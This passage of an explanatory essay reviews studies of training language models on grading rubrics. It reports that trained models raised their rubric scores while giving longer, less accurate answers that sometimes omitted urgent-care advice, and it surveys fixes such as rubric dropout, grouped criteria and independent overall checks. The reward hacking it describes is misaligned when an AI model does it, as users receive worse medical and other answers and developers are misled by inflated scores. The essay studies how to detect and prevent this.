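A better judge can't fix an incomplete rubric, the problem Sadler described for student essays. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this with the medical model trained under the strong judge. The panel compared the model's answers to 500 questions from before and after this training. With the rubrics, the panel preferred the later answers on 85.8% of questions. When judging overall quality without a rubric, it preferred the earlier answers on 78.4%.

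The panel's ratings without rubrics, on a scale from 1 to 7, help explain the reversal. The last column gives the change on HealthBench questions.

| Quality | Base model | Trained model | Change | Change on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
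| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

About 90% of the weight in the training rubrics was for including something, such as a fact or a warning, and less than 9% was for avoiding errors and other faults. Listing what a good answer contains is easier than listing all the ways an answer can mislead. During training, the answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters and made more claims, including more false ones. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that this is a correlation. They did not train a second model on rubrics with more penalties to see whether the decline would disappear.

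The judges who preferred the base model were the same three AI models as before, and nobody checked their overall verdicts against doctors' verdicts. They rated the five qualities separately before giving an overall score, as Kahneman recommended interviewers do, so their judgment was not holistic in the strict sense. Their instructions also told them to mark an answer with many items, several of them wrong, below a shorter and fully accurate one. This rule is sensible for medical advice, but it was likely to count against the trained model. The two methods that gave opposite results were therefore a long list of specific criteria added up by a formula and five broad ratings followed by a free verdict.

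It was also much weaker on HealthBench. Among the 718 questions where both methods produced a winner, the trained model won on 68% by rubric score, while the judges without a rubric favoured the base model on 57%. Training lengthened the answers less on these questions, to about 3,400 characters, which may be why those judges favoured the base model less often here.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found the same conflict in another model. Training on medical rubrics raised Qwen3-4B's score on HealthBench's detailed criteria from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on criteria that physicians had agreed on and the researchers had kept out of training. Those criteria covered the most important decisions, such as stating clearly that a patient needs emergency care. The researchers then asked two AI judges, without giving them a rubric, to choose between answers in four subjects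 from before and after training.

| Subject | DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model | GPT-5.6 Luna preferred the untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 66% | 94% |
| Science | 1% | 90% |
| Dialogue | 24% | 45% |
| Writing | 0% | 1% |

Training on rubrics apparently improved the writing and, less clearly, the dialogue, so rubric scores can rise without the answers getting worse. In science the two judges disagreed almost completely, and we can't tell which was right without an outcome to check them against.

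### Making the rubric harder to exploit

Yang and colleagues proposed *rubric dropout*, which removes a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step. A trick that satisfies one criterion then earns points only some of the time, while a generally better answer scores well whichever criteria remain. For the 8-billion-parameter model, dropping about half the criteria raised the average score given by the stronger judge late in training from 50.4% to 57.4% in science and from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine.

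The method slowed the decline but did not stop it. In science, the score fell 16 to 18 points from its peak with dropout and 21.5 without it. The training judge still overrated the model by 38 points in medicine and 30 in science. Dropping about 60% of the criteria worked slightly worse than dropping none, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything important.

The medical gains are less certain than the scientific ones. The largest medical gain, for a 4-billion-parameter model, was from 23.2% to 26.2%, but the model scored 23.1% when Yang and colleagues repeated that training run. They trained most of their other models only once per setting. Their finding that a scheme for shifting weight towards the most informative criteria scored 1.2 points lower than no remedy is similarly uncertain.

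Xia and colleagues looked for the cause in the rubric. In their chat experiment, the total score rose while the conciseness score steadily fell, because conciseness had few criteria and other qualities had many. They sorted the criteria into a few broad dimensions, standardised each dimension's score within every group of answers, and gave the dimensions equal weight. This is close to Dawes's method, applied to dimensions instead of single criteria. Their method prevents a quality from dominating just because it has many criteria.

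Late in training, the gains over training on the ordinary total ranged from 1.92 points in medicine to 8.99 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The GPQA result is the most convincing because the questions are multiple-choice and have known answers. Xia and colleagues' method beat rubric dropout by 4.75 points on GPQA but only matched it in medicine, where the criteria were already spread more evenly. The neglected dimensions still declined, though less steeply.

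*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the problem to adding up points, because in any sum, points for easy criteria can make up for missing an essential one. It proposes sorting the criteria into two to five groups and giving credit for a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it. Each group also has a condition that cancels its credit, such as delaying urgent care. This method raised the score on the physicians' criteria from 26.0 to 36.8 and slightly improved the score on the detailed criteria. The untrained model still scored far higher on the physicians' criteria, at 54.1, although it met fewer of the detailed ones.

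Other teams change the criteria. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repair a rubric before training begins. One AI system writes a poor answer that satisfies every criterion, a second confirms that the answer is poor, and a third revises the rubric to catch the fault. After several rounds, the rubrics picked the preferred answer in 77.09% of pairs, 3.12 points more than the best rival method. The figure was 71.69% when an AI system described possible faults without writing a bad answer. Models trained on the repaired rubrics did best in 13 of 15 comparisons, including all those that adjusted for length or style. This suggests less reward hacking, but the team did not measure it during training. The method also depends on an AI judge to recognise a poor answer, so any fault the judge misses will stay in the rubric.

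Fan and Yoon revise the rubric during training. For each criterion, their judge scores whether an answer meets it, contains the required content, and supports that content, and only the lowest of the three scores counts. Between training stages, they clarify criteria that the judge has misapplied and give more weight to those the model keeps failing. On PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions with known answers, their method beat ordinary training with a fixed judge by 6.0 to 20.4 points. The gains on the hard part of HealthBench were 2.46 to 3.19 points.

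Most of the PubMedQA advantage disappears when the method is compared with the best alternative Fan and Yoon tried, which came within 0.2 to 1.8 points. They also trained each model only once. A new model trained on the finished rubric from the start achieved only 5.0% of the full method's gain on HealthBench and 20.7% on a dental test. A rubric that suits one stage of training may therefore be of little use at another, so a developer can't expect to write one good rubric and use it throughout training.

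### An overall check outside the training

Overall judgments are used for an easier task here than in Meehl's comparisons, because a developer needs to know only whether the model is getting better or worse on average. Even a rather poor judge can tell. Suppose a reviewer picks the better of two answers only 60% of the time. If a trained model's answers are all better than the base model's, she will prefer the trained model's answer in about 300 of 500 pairs, give or take about 20, and even the low end of that range is clearly more than half. Her random errors cancel out over the 500 pairs, but any error that always favours the same model will remain.

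The check works because the model has not trained against it, and separate criteria can have the same advantage. Yang and colleagues detected the decline with a stronger judge that scored separate criteria, and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* detected it with the physicians' criteria. But someone had to know in advance that those criteria mattered, whereas an overall judgment can also reflect a fault that nobody thought to list, as Sadler argued.

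Some evidence also supports using overall judgment during training. In the medical experiment in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, having an AI judge read the same criteria but give one score for the whole list, instead of adding up separate verdicts, recovered nearly 40% of the loss on the physicians' criteria. Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered a third. Combining the criteria by judgment did less harm than adding up the verdicts, contrary to what the research on fixed cases would suggest. The result comes from small models and AI judges, and most of the loss remained.

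Xia and colleagues use an overall score to fill the gaps in a rubric. They take a score from a model trained on preferences between whole answers, remove the part that the rubric already explains, and add the rest to the training reward. They tested this only on chat, where it worked better than training on either score alone or on the sum of the two. The result resembles Ganzach and colleagues' finding that adding interviewers' overall judgments to their separate ratings improved predictions. Once the overall score is part of the reward, however, the model can learn to exploit that score's errors too, so the developer needs another check outside the reward.

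Even a check that is not part of the reward loses some independence as developers use it. If a developer trains twenty versions of a model and releases the one that scores best on the check, part of that version's lead will be error, as in the mild case of selection. If the developer keeps changing the rubric until results on the check improve, the check indirectly guides the training. The final comparison should therefore use new questions and, if possible, a reviewer whose earlier verdicts were not used in development.

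An independent reviewer can still share the training judge's biases. If both favor long, confident answers, the check will show an improvement that didn't happen. The developer of the hotel chatbot could ask an employment lawyer, who knows the legal rest period, to compare answers from before and after training without telling her which are which.
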